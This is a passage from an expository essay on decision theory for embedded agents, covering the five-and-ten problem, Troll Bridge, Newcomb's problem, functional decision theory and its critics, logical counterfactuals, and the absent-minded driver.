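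These agents do well on provably fair problems. A problem is fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does, not on how it came to do it, and provably fair if this can be proved in provability logic. For every such problem, there is a true statement that, when added to PA as an axiom, lets the agent get the best outcome any agent could get. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* strengthens this by proving that, on any provably fair problem, the proof-based agent does at least as well as any given rival, provided that the agent's proof system can prove what the rival does and gets.

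The original theorem is less impressive than it sounds, because its proof adds the true table of acts and outcomes to PA as the new axiom. This table is the function that a Cartesian agent starts with. The theorem therefore shows that a proof-based agent can use the table, but not how the agent would get it. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can derive the table from the code of $U$ in PA alone.

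No single agent can do best on every fair problem. For any agent, one can construct a problem that runs a copy of it, gives the second-best outcome to anyone who does what the copy does, and gives the best outcome to anyone who does something else. The problem is fair because the outcome depends only on the act, but the original agent always gets the second-best outcome, while a program that blindly chooses a different act gets the best. This is why the theorem lets the extra axiom vary from problem to problem.

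### Uncertainty and exploration

A natural response to the five-and-ten problem is that no real agent is certain what it will do, because its hardware might fail, for example. If the agent's prior never gives any act a probability of zero, it never has to divide by zero.

This ensures that every act has a conditional expectation, but not that the expectation is sensible. Suppose an agent expects to take the five, and believes it would take the ten only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, a one-in-a-million event. Suppose also that a damaged agent would lose the money nine times out of ten. Then the expected payoff conditional on taking the ten is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the agent takes the five, as it expected. (Demski and Garrabrant give a similar example about an agent that always takes the left path.) Uncertainty about the situation doesn't remove the logical problem either, because an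 agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the whole Löbian argument on the assumption that it does.

The agent can get better data by experimenting. In epsilon-exploration, it does each act with some small probability $\varepsilon$, whatever it believes about the act. If it faces the five-and-ten problem many times, it sometimes takes the ten, receives 10, and learns what the ten is worth. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat the exploratory rounds as a special case and learn nothing about the ordinary ones. One way to prevent such predictions, closely related to the chicken rule, is to have the agent do something else whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

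*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2021) mentions that an agent that keeps trying every action will eventually press a button that destroys the world. Exploration may also teach the agent the wrong lesson, because it shows only what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, since the interviewer could not have predicted it and may regard it as a freak event. But if the applicant learns from such thefts that stealing is worthwhile, the interviewer will foresee that it would steal and will not hire it.

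### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat devised the main objection to all of these repairs. His original version, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, is much like the five-and-ten problem: one act yields 5, and the other yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. He was arguing against the idea that one could recognize real counterfactuals by the length of their proofs. On one version of that idea, "if I take the ten, I get 0" is spurious if its shortest proof starts by showing that the agent won't take the ten.

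Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) retells the problem as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, and wading through the stream is worth 0. A troll blows up the bridge, which is worth −10, if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason".

In the version with probabilities, the agent gives probability 1 to whatever its system proves and 0 to whatever its system refutes. It also follows a chicken rule, which makes it take any action it gives probability 0. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays off the bridge if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If the agent's system is consistent, that never happens, so the agent could cross and collect 10.

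It doesn't, however. Let Q be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose Q is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent must have crossed either because crossing had the higher expected utility or because of the chicken rule.
3. Since Q is provable, the agent expects −10 from crossing, which is worse than 0. So it must have crossed because of the chicken rule.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10. So if Q is provable, Q is true.
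5. The system can carry out this argument itself. By Löb's theorem, it proves Q, and the agent stays off the bridge.

The agent in the proof refuses to cross because it is certain that the explosion would happen, not because it is cautious. An agent that gave probability $p$ to its logic being inconsistent and weighed the risk in the ordinary way would cross whenever $10(1-p) - 10p$ is positive, that is, whenever $p$ is below one half. The agent in the proof refuses however small $p$ is, and would refuse even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point. Limiting the agent's reasoning does not help much, since the argument applies to any agent that accepts the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one.

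Random exploration is also a dumb reason to cross, so the troll can blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses to explore. The agent then concludes from a similar proof that crossing is always bad. Demski considers an exploring agent based on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Such an agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each crossing, before it finds the proof and stops. But a simple learning program that does no logical reasoning can keep crossing forever if its initial estimate of the payoff from crossing is high enough.

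One reader argued that the agent is not making a mistake. To cross, the agent must first prove that crossing is good, which requires proving that its own logic is consistent, and only an inconsistent system can prove that. So if the agent did cross, the bridge really would blow up. Demski replies that an agent should not normally evaluate an act by assuming that it would have to be insane to do it. A chess player who did this might reject a good move only because she expected to reject it and therefore took playing it as a sign of insanity.

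I think the reader has a point about agents that require proof, and Demski accepts that such an agent can't be blamed for not crossing the bridge. The point is much weaker against the agent that uses probabilities, which could have crossed for the good reason that it expected to do better by crossing.

The agent at the bridge makes the same kind of error as the agent that fears cosmic rays, since each evaluates an act by imagining the odd circumstances in which it would take that act. Demski compares this to EDT, which treats an act as evidence about the hidden state of the world. Here the hidden state is whether the agent's own logic is consistent, and the agent reasons as if staying off the bridge could keep it consistent.

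An agent with a chicken rule fails at Troll Bridge, but an agent without one is vulnerable to ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common. Demski allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard, and that agents may have to remain vulnerable to it.

### Learned counterfactuals

Demski later proposed giving the agent a separate set of expectations about what each act would lead to, instead of deriving counterfactuals from logic or conditional probabilities. The agent revises these expectations from experience. They begin as subjective opinions, like the probabilities in a Bayesian prior, and have to meet only a few conditions. The basic one is that the agent's expectation for the act it takes must match what happens.

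This blocks the Troll Bridge proof at step 3. If Q is provable, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing is −10, but its counterfactual expectation can still be 10. The agent may therefore cross because crossing looks like a good idea, and then the bridge holds. The system can no longer prove "if Q is provable, then Q", so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. With no proof of Q, the conditional expectation can also be 10.

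Demski argues that if the two expectations didn't agree in the end, someone could offer the agent a set of bets on which it was sure to lose money. He therefore wants them to be equal in every situation that really arises, but to be able to differ in hypothetical ones, such as the supposition that Q is provable. The troll could respond by blowing up the bridge whenever the two differ. But it would then be punishing every agent that doesn't reason like EDT. Since an EDT agent doesn't cross either, no agent could ever get across, and so the agent would have nothing to regret.

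Demski acknowledged that he had not constructed an agent that works this way. He wanted the agent to explore only when the information is worth the risk, as the agent with the lever and the button does. He expected that proving such an agent learns well would require assuming that the world contains no traps, meaning acts with irreversible bad consequences. An agent also gets no feedback on acts it doesn't take, so one that starts out convinced that the bridge will blow up never crosses it and never finds out that it was wrong. Demski suspected that, with only the basic condition in place, some false beliefs about untaken acts could last forever, and he had not settled which further conditions would remove them without bringing back the Troll Bridge proof.

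Others have suggested that the agent needs a less complete model of the world. *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) tells the story of a customer who sues a delivery robot because it promised to use the shortest route but launched a pizza on a course that took an hour. The customer shows the court a simulation in which a different launch takes 15 minutes. The robot objects that this simulation leaves out the robot. It argues that a full simulation of its station, including its own program, only ever shows the launch it actually made, so what any other launch would have done is a matter of opinion.

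The judge sides with the customer, and the end of the story gives a good reason to agree. A robot that tries to plan with the full simulation sees itself starting a simulation, in which it starts another, until the computer runs out of memory. The simulation useful for planning takes the launch as an input and contains nothing that would determine it. Leaving the agent out therefore saves effort and is also necessary for the comparison. The story ends with the question of whether a complete simulation could ever be used for planning as well.

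But someone has to decide what to leave out. Demski and Garrabrant observe that anyone who sets up a decision problem has already divided the universe into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole in it, "which is most of the work". This is easy in the pizza story because the robot affects the delivery only through the launch. It is much harder if the world contains copies or predictions of the agent, which might also have to be left out. Benson-Tilsen notes that in a simple universe one could get correct answers by replacing the agent with other programs. He uses proofs about the agent itself because he wants to understand agents that can recognize their own copies by logic. FDT uses logical counterfactuals for the same purpose, but critics dispute whether there are any facts about them, as the next section explains.

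Assumption 2 survives with a repair. An embedded agent can't just assume that every act has a value, but on provably fair problems a proof-based agent can compare the acts correctly if its proof system is strong enough. However, the agent must be unable to prove in advance what it will not do, and the guarantee doesn't cover worlds like Troll Bridge, where the outcome depends on why the agent acts.

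## Acts mirrored elsewhere: Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

The third Cartesian assumption is that an act matters only through what it causes. This is plausible when nothing else in the world depends on the reasoning behind the act. But a predictor may have worked out the agent's choice in advance, or a copy of the agent may be making the same choice in another room. The agent causes neither the prediction nor the copy's act, yet its own act is strong evidence about both.

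### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who is right 99% of the time puts the million in box B if she expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

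| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

EDT treats the act as evidence about the prediction. Taking one box makes it 99% likely that box B is full, and taking both makes it 99% likely that it is empty:

$$\text{one box: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000$$

$$\text{both boxes: } 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

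CDT gives box B the same probability $p$ of being full whatever the agent does, because the choice can't change its contents. Taking only box B is then worth $1{,}000{,}000\,p$ and taking both boxes is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000$, so CDT recommends taking both for every value of $p$. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so a CDT agent usually finds box B empty and leaves with $1,000.

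The predictor can be much less accurate than this. If she is right with probability $q$, EDT recommends taking one box whenever $q$ is above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and each choose to cooperate or defect. They know that they reason in the same way, and each cares only about her own money. The table gives the agent's payoff first.

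| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 / $1,000,000 | $0 / $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 / $0 | $1,000 / $1,000 |

Whatever the twin does, the agent gets $1,000 more by defecting, so CDT recommends defection. The twin reasons the same way, so both defect and get $1,000 each. EDT recommends cooperation, because cooperating is evidence that the twin cooperates too. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem. The agent's four payoffs are the same, and the twin's choice replaces the contents of box B.

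A program that is part of its world can easily meet a perfect twin or a reliable predictor, though few people ever will. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, considers Newcomb's situation so rare in worlds like ours that a designer could ignore it, but anyone who has a deterministic program's code and input can predict its output by running it first, which is roughly what software testers do. They can also give the program a twin by running the same code on a second machine. If both runs receive the same input, they return the same output. This requires no signal between them, just as two working calculators display the same sum without communicating.

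### The case for taking both boxes

Causal theorists know that one-boxers tend to end up richer, but many deny that this makes one-boxing rational. A friend who could see into box B would want the agent to take both boxes, whether box B held a million dollars or nothing. A two-boxer always leaves with $1,000 more than a one-boxer who faced the same contents. One-boxers are richer only because the predictor gave them better options. As the decision theorist James Joyce puts it, the predictor rewards irrationality. Someone could also reward agents for choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet, but that wouldn't make it a rational way to choose.

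Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who proposed FDT, answer this in *Functional Decision Theory*. The alphabet predictor pays agents for how they decide, while Newcomb's predictor pays them for what she expects them to do. To get the million, an agent only has to predictably take one box. They add that a CDT agent who heard about the problem early enough would bind herself to take one box, because this would cause the predictor to fill that box. By CDT's own standard, agents should therefore stop following CDT in future problems of this kind.

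Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept this consequence and distinguish the rational act from the most profitable disposition. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a LessWrong essay, limits decision theory to the rational act and treats how to program an AI as a separate subject. One reader objected that this wins the argument by definition.

Schwarz accepts that an engineer could reasonably ask which decision rule would earn an agent the most over its lifetime, but he thinks the answer depends on the environment and on what the agent wants. He would build a CDT agent that cares about others. Suppose the agent in the table above values her twin's money as much as her own. If the twin cooperates, cooperating is worth $2,000,000 to her and defecting $1,001,000. If the twin defects, cooperating is worth $1,001,000 and defecting $2,000, so CDT recommends cooperating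 in either case. But making the agent care about others changes what she wants, so it doesn't help a designer whose agent has a fixed goal, and it doesn't change what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem.

### Managing the news

EDT looks better than CDT so far if earnings are the only test, but it faces a classic objection, the smoking lesion problem. In the problem's imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer. Some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. EDT seems to recommend not smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion, even though abstaining does nothing to prevent the cancer. Lewis called this sort of reasoning "managing the news."

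Ellery Eells gave the best-known reply, the "tickle defense". If the lesion leads people to smoke by making them want to, the agent can notice whether she has the desire (the tickle) before she chooses. Once she knows about the desire, smoking tells her nothing more about the lesion:

$$P(\text{lesion} \mid \text{desire, smoke}) = P(\text{lesion} \mid \text{desire})$$

With this defense, EDT recommends smoking. But the defense can also lead EDT to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so evidential theorists who favor one-boxing have reason to be careful with it. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers give up the smoking lesion problem, because in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion.

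They prefer a case called XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exactly one of these is true". An agent has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of two conditions holds:

- the house has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter;
- the house has termites, and she will not pay.

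The letter arrives and explains all this. EDT recommends paying, since paying now would mean that there are no termites, even though the money has no effect on them. Suppose the predictor never errs and one house in a hundred has termites. An agent who always refuses loses 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 on average. An agent who always pays loses another 0.99 × $1,000 = $990, because she gets the letter whenever her house is sound. The tickle defense doesn't help her, since she may already know all her own motives.

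An evidential theorist can reply that, among people who receive the letter, those who pay are the ones without termites. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) note in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that CDT, unlike EDT, holds fixed whatever is outside the agent's control, and they find it far from clear that omitting this step is irrational. They also don't count one-boxing as proof that EDT mismanages the news, because other theories recommend one-boxing without managing the news.

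Another reply is that an EDT agent who chose a policy before the letter arrived would refuse, because refusing loses $10,000 rather than $10,990. This is updateless choice, which the next section examines. It may not cover every case. *Operationalizing FDT* describes a variant in which an agent discovers, very early in life, a proof that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money doesn't affect whether it dies. The agent discovered the proof before it had ever thought of choosing policies in advance, so it has no earlier commitment to rely on.

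### Bets on the laws of nature

CDT can go wrong even without predictors or copies. The philosopher Arif Ahmed constructed two examples that need only determinism, meaning that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens.

In the first, let $L$ be a complete set of deterministic laws. The agent is almost certain that $L$ is true. It can affirm $L$ or deny it, and it wins $1 if it is right. Obviously it should affirm. But CDT asks what would happen if the agent did something else, and on the standard account this means keeping the past as it was. If $L$ is true, $L$ and the past together imply what the agent does. For the agent to do something else after the same past, $L$ would have to be false. The payoffs are therefore as follows:

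| | $L$ is true and the agent will affirm it | $L$ is true and the agent will deny it | $L$ is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirm | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| Deny | $1 | $0 | $1 |

In the first column, the agent affirms $L$ and is right, but if it had denied $L$, $L$ would have been false and the denial would have been right too. In the second column, the agent is wrong either way for the same reason. Denying $L$ is never worse than affirming it and is better if $L$ is false. So CDT recommends denying $L$, however good the evidence for $L$ is.

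The second example is a choice between two bets on whether the distant past determined that the agent would take the second bet. If it did, the first bet wins $10 and the second wins $1. If it didn't, the first bet loses $1 and the second loses $10. The agent can't affect the distant past, and the first bet is $9 better either way, so CDT recommends it. But in a deterministic world, everyone who takes the first bet loses $1 and everyone who takes the second wins $1.

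Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren blame the standard account of counterfactuals, not CDT itself. Their "law-abiding" version of CDT holds the laws fixed when the agent considers another act. Affirming $L$ then wins in the first two columns and denying it wins only in the last, so this version recommends affirming any set of laws that is more likely true than false. It also favors the second bet in the second example.

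A drawback of this rule is that the past would have been different if the agent had acted differently. An agent that obeys the laws of nature still need not take one box, since a microscopic difference in the past might change its act without changing the prediction. But the rule no longer treats an act as an intervention from outside. In a deterministic world, an embedded agent could not escape the influences that $\mathrm{do}(a)$ cuts without breaking a law of nature.

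### Functional decision theory

FDT is meant to recommend taking one box, cooperating with the twin and refusing the blackmailer, all by a single rule. It relies on what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems depend subjunctively on the same function if both compute it, as the two calculators do. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent also computes the agent's decision function, at least approximately, but a lesion does not.

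The agent has a probability distribution $P$, observations $x$, and a graph $G$ of what depends on what. Some of the variables in the graph stand for physical facts. Others stand for mathematical facts, including the output of the agent's own decision function. The rule in *Functional Decision Theory* is

$$\underset{a}{\arg\max}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(P, G, x) = a)\big)$$

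where $V$ is utility. CDT sets the agent's physical act and follows the consequences through the graph. FDT sets the output of the function, so the act changes along with every copy and prediction of it.

In Newcomb's problem, FDT gives the same values as EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, because the prediction changes with the output of the agent's algorithm. In the smoking lesion problem, FDT recommends smoking, as CDT does, because changing the output doesn't affect the lesion. It also recommends not paying in XOR blackmail, because whether there are termites doesn't depend on the agent's algorithm.

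FDT departs from both older theories in Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take it to town only if she believes that it will then pay her $1,000, and she can tell with 99% accuracy whether it will. Dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once the agent is in town, CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money, since the agent is already safe. The driver foresees this and usually leaves such agents behind. FDT compares the two outputs of the algorithm as follows:

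$$\text{pay: } 0.99 \times (-1{,}000) + 0.01 \times (-1{,}000{,}000) = -10{,}990$$

$$\text{refuse: } 0.99 \times (-1{,}000{,}000) + 0.01 \times 0 = -990{,}000$$

The FDT agent pays even though it is already safe in town. A CDT agent conditions on its observation, whereas an FDT agent uses the observation to choose which output to vary, in this case the output for the input "I am in town".

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) applies FDT to another problem. Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for the man tomorrow. Death's appointment book, written in advance, almost certainly names the city where the man will be. The man can stay or spend an exhausting night fleeing to Aleppo. Under CDT, the more confident he is that he will be in one city, the better the other looks. Under FDT, he stays, because the book would have named Aleppo if his algorithm had sent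 him there.

### Paying for choices one never faces

Many people find the hitchhiker's payment reasonable, but FDT looks much worse in other problems with the same structure. Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer and will never face a similar situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because the blackmailer would probably have left alone someone known to refuse. Schwarz calls this advice insane, because it is too late to avoid the blackmail.

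The philosopher William MacAskill devised a starker version, which *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* retells. An agent, alone in the universe, must take one of two transparent boxes. The left one contains a live bomb, and the right one is safe but costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in the left box because he expected the agent to see it and take the right one. FDT recommends taking the left box and dying. Measured over all the cases that might have arisen, this is the better policy unless the agent values its life at more than $10^{26}$ dollars. But since the agent can see the bomb, the advice is easier to understand as a demand to cooperate with its past self, who would have liked to be committed to the left box.

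FDT's supporters answer, correctly, that agents who follow it almost never see the bomb or the blackmailer. This doesn't settle the dispute, because a CDT agent still does better in the situation it actually faces, even though an FDT agent does better on average over the situations it might have faced. Neither side has shown from neutral premises that its measure is the right one.

Schwarz's Procreation case also threatens the claim about averages. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he values existing even more than he dislikes misery. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. A CDT agent with the same father would also exist, but would remain childless and be happier. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional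 Decision Theory* quotes a writer named Heighn, who replies that the case is unfair because it punishes followers of FDT through the father. That may be right, but causal theorists make much the same complaint about Newcomb's predictor.

### Is the rule well defined?

Everything so far takes the graph $G$ as given. An agent can learn a graph of causes by observation and experiment, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a comparable method for graphs that include mathematical facts, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus* contains a similar admission.

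Schwarz also thinks the rule changes the question the agent has to answer. An agent normally considers what would happen if it did some act. Under FDT, it considers what would happen if a certain function returned that act, and the answers can differ. In the blackmail case, refusal gets its value under FDT mainly from situations in which no blackmailer turns up and the agent has nothing to refuse.

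The new question also requires supposing something impossible. If a function returns "two boxes" on a given input, it must do so as a matter of mathematics. A conditional that begins "if it returned 'one box'" is therefore a counterpossible, a conditional whose first part could not be true. It is also a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would follow if a computation returned something else. Schwarz doubts that the agent can have coherent probabilities under such a supposition. The agent would presumably stay certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. It would then give probability 1 to arithmetic and probability 0 to something arithmetic implies, which the probability axioms forbid.

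Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* offers a way around part of this problem. The phrase "my decision algorithm" can refer to one particular function or to whichever function the agent uses. On the second reading, "if my algorithm returned 'one box'" describes an ordinary possibility, because the agent might have used a different algorithm. This is usually the right reading for people, who don't know what algorithm they use. But a program that has read its own source code may be certain which function it computes, and remain certain under any supposition. For such a program, supposing that its algorithm returned a different output is again supposing something impossible.

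Kocurek, himself a causal decision theorist, thinks philosophers can still deal with counterpossible reasoning, which starts from an impossible supposition. He treats it as a change in what the agent's words mean. The theorist keeps classical logic for stating the probability axioms, while the agent's "not" and "and" may take other meanings under the supposition. This answers the worry about coherence, but it doesn't settle which reinterpretations are reasonable. Kocurek says that depends on context, and FDT needs an answer to work out what the predictor would have done.

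In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicata, 2026) argues that there is no solution to the problem of saying what would be true if a computer program that returns one output had returned another. She assumes a mathematical theory, such as Peano arithmetic, that can prove the output of any program that halts. Adding a different output to this theory produces a contradiction, and in classical logic a contradiction implies everything. To avoid this, we have to remove some of the arithmetic, and the theory doesn't specify which part.

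It is hard to change one mathematical fact without changing others, whereas cutting one arrow in a causal graph leaves the rest of the world in place. Suppose 6288 + 1048 were 7337 instead of 7336. Since 6288 + 1049 is also 7337, it would follow that 1048 equals 1049. *Sketch validity criterion for logical counterfactuals* gives the example of 2 + 2 = 5, which would alter almost every other sum. jessicata concludes that logical counterfactuals of this kind do not exist and that FDT is therefore ill-defined.

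An earlier post, *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, describes a robot that discovers its source code, takes act X, and then confirms by simulation that the code outputs X. The robot wonders what would have happened if it had taken Y. One of the post's alternatives is to say that the robot's source code would have been different. This resembles Kocurek's second reading, but it leaves open whether the twin would have used the same new code if the agent had used different code. The agent gets the benefit of cooperating only if her twin would have.

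### Logical causation from ignorance

Yudkowsky and Soares once called the difficulty technical, not philosophical. They noted that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an open conjecture were false, even though its falsity may be impossible. The comparison holds only while the mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true. Several proposals therefore define logical counterfactuals by what an agent would believe if it had not yet worked out its own choice. Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, gives an informal scheme for building them by erasing information from the agent's state of knowledge.

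*Operationalizing FDT* goes further and tries to recover the graph itself. In an ordinary causal graph, the arrows imply which variables are independent once others are known. Suppose an agent's algorithm determines both its act and a driver's prediction. The prediction is evidence about the act only until the agent knows the algorithm's output. An agent could use patterns like this to infer which mathematical facts influence which others, provided it has probabilities for facts it hasn't worked out yet.

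The post considers three sources for these probabilities or for the dependencies themselves. The agent could use its own model of the world, if it had some way to forget what it already knows. It could go back to an earlier stage of logical induction, the method behind Demski's exploring agent at the troll's bridge. Or it could count two facts as dependent if an argument for one helps shorten an argument for the other, which would work even for facts it already knows.

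The agent then has to suppose a different output, and the post distinguishes four ways to do so. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the graph runs from "my algorithm pays" to the driver's prediction and on to "I am in town". In ordinary causation, the effects of a choice lie in the future, so the agent can't have observed them when it chooses. Here, it has already observed an effect of its own algorithm, and the result depends on whether it forgets that observation:

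| Version | Cuts the influences on the choice | Forgets the effects of the choice | Pays the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 (ordinary EDT) | No | No | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes |

Version 2 is a logical counterpart of CDT, and version 4 is a form of EDT with forgetting. The post leaves the choice between them open.

This partly answers Taylor. The agent no longer needs a fact about what a program would have returned, only a set of beliefs from before it knew what the program returns. But different states of ignorance may give different graphs, and several graphs can fit the same pattern of independence. The post expresses the hope that real situations contain enough variables to rule out all but one graph. Its full procedure still relies on intuition at one step.

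FDT can also lead an agent to bet badly. Suppose experimenters toss a coin and put someone to sleep. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and at the second waking she doesn't remember the first. On one common view, she should give tails a probability of 2/3 each time she wakes. If her algorithm accepts a bet, it accepts it at both wakings after tails, so FDT counts the tails payoff twice. She then bets as if the odds on tails were 4 to 1, when 2 to 1 would be fair. To prevent this, the post has the agent give up the way of updating that leads to 2/3. This fix requires an arbitrary boundary between working something out in one's head and using a calculator.

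*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory 1* attempts less. The agent only looks for a correspondence it can exploit between itself and a copy or predictor. The correspondence may be partial, as between two calculators with different keys. Against an identical copy, the agent needs to know only that both will cooperate or both will defect. This approach seems enough for the twin prisoner's dilemma, but it gives little guidance when the other program merely resembles the agent.

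Even when agents are exact copies, FDT doesn't always determine what they should do. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 identical agents with serial numbers. If at least one pays $1 to volunteer, everyone who didn't volunteer gets $1,000,000. A version of FDT that chooses whole policies can designate one volunteer, but a thousand such policies are equally good. The agents coordinate only if they all break the tie the same way, and the FDT formula has no rule for doing so. A version that chooses single acts might treat the differently numbered agents as independent, in which case nobody volunteers.

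Assumption 3 fails. A CDT program that plays against its own copy gets $1,000 where it could have had $1,000,000, and CDT itself would recommend adopting another rule beforehand. Many causal theorists would still say that the assumption survives, because they hold that two-boxing is rational even when it leaves the agent with less money. A replacement has to distinguish what a choice determines from what is merely correlated with it. EDT is precise but doesn't make this distinction, so it pays the blackmailer. FDT does, but only after somebody has supplied the dependency graph, and nobody has yet defined that graph for an agent that knows its own code.

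## Acts or policies: the absent-minded driver

An agent can choose a whole policy before it observes anything, or it can choose the best act at each point, given what it has seen so far. The fourth Cartesian assumption is that both methods lead to the same behavior. This is a theorem for an agent that never forgets what it has observed and done. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, state the well-known result that such an agent's policy is optimal exactly when the agent never finds a reason to depart from it while following it.

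An embedded agent can fall outside this theorem in two ways. It may be unable to tell apart the occasions on which it chooses, because its memory is limited or because the same program is running in several places. The outcome may also depend on what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose.

### The driver's plan

In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, a man in a bar is planning his drive home. To get home he has to take the second exit off the highway, which is worth 4. The first exit leads into a disastrous area and is worth 0. If he passes both exits, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

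If he always exits, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance. Suppose he continues with probability $p$ at every intersection. His expected payoff is

$$V(p) = (1-p)\cdot 0 + p(1-p)\cdot 4 + p^2 \cdot 1 = 4p - 3p^2$$

Tossing a coin gives 5/4. The best value of $p$ is 2/3, which gives 4/3.

An agent that maximizes expected utility normally gains nothing by randomizing. The driver gains because chance lets him act differently at two places he can't tell apart. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomizing can be strictly better only for an agent that may fail to distinguish a situation from an earlier one on the same path. A program that restarts without its stored data is in this position. As LessWrong's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* points out, the driver's two choices are correlated like the twins' choices in the prisoner's dilemma, but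 the correlation comes from his poor memory and involves no predictor.

### The view from an intersection

When the driver reaches an intersection, he learns nothing new, since he knew he would reach one, and he still wants the same things. But to calculate the value of exiting, he needs a self-locating belief, a belief about where or when in the world he is. If he made thirty such trips, he would reach the first intersection thirty times and the second about twenty times, so he gives probability 3/5 to being at the first. Philosophers call this weighting by expected visits the self-indication assumption, or SIA.

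A careless driver might keep the 3/5 fixed and look for the value of $p$ that is best from here on:

$$\tfrac{3}{5}\,(4p - 3p^2) + \tfrac{2}{5}\,\big(4(1-p) + p\big)$$

This is highest at $p = 1/3$, so he now wants to continue only half as often as he planned. But if he continued with probability 1/3, the intersection he was at would be the first one 3/4 of the time, and repeating the calculation with that belief gives $p = 1/2$. Only $p = 4/9$ is optimal given the belief it produces. A driver who follows it averages 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the 4/3 he would have averaged by sticking to his plan.

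The formula goes wrong because the choice at the second intersection appears in both terms, once as the future choice of a driver at the first intersection and once as the present choice of a driver at the second.

The causal calculation avoids this. The driver varies only the choice he is making now, and assumes that at any other intersection he continues with probability 2/3, as planned:

$$\text{exit: } \tfrac{3}{5}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{2}{5}\cdot 4 = \tfrac{8}{5}$$

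$$\text{continue: } \tfrac{3}{5}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 4 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 1\right) + \tfrac{2}{5}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{8}{5}$$

Since both acts are equally good, he has no reason to change the plan. (The value is 8/5 rather than 4/3 because the weighting counts a trip twice if it reaches both intersections, and those are the trips that pay something.)

The result depends on the weighting. If the driver instead divides the probability of each trip equally among the intersections it reaches, he gives the first intersection probability 2/3. Exiting is then worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he would drive past every exit and end up at the motel.

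Piccione and Rubinstein left open whether the causal calculation is right. They thought the driver could reasonably treat his other choice as fixed, but could also reasonably expect to choose the same way again. They suggested that the problem might come from applying expected utility at all, because Savage's states don't depend on the agent's acts, whereas "I am at the second intersection" does. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry answered that the considerations at the bar and on the road differ but never conflict.

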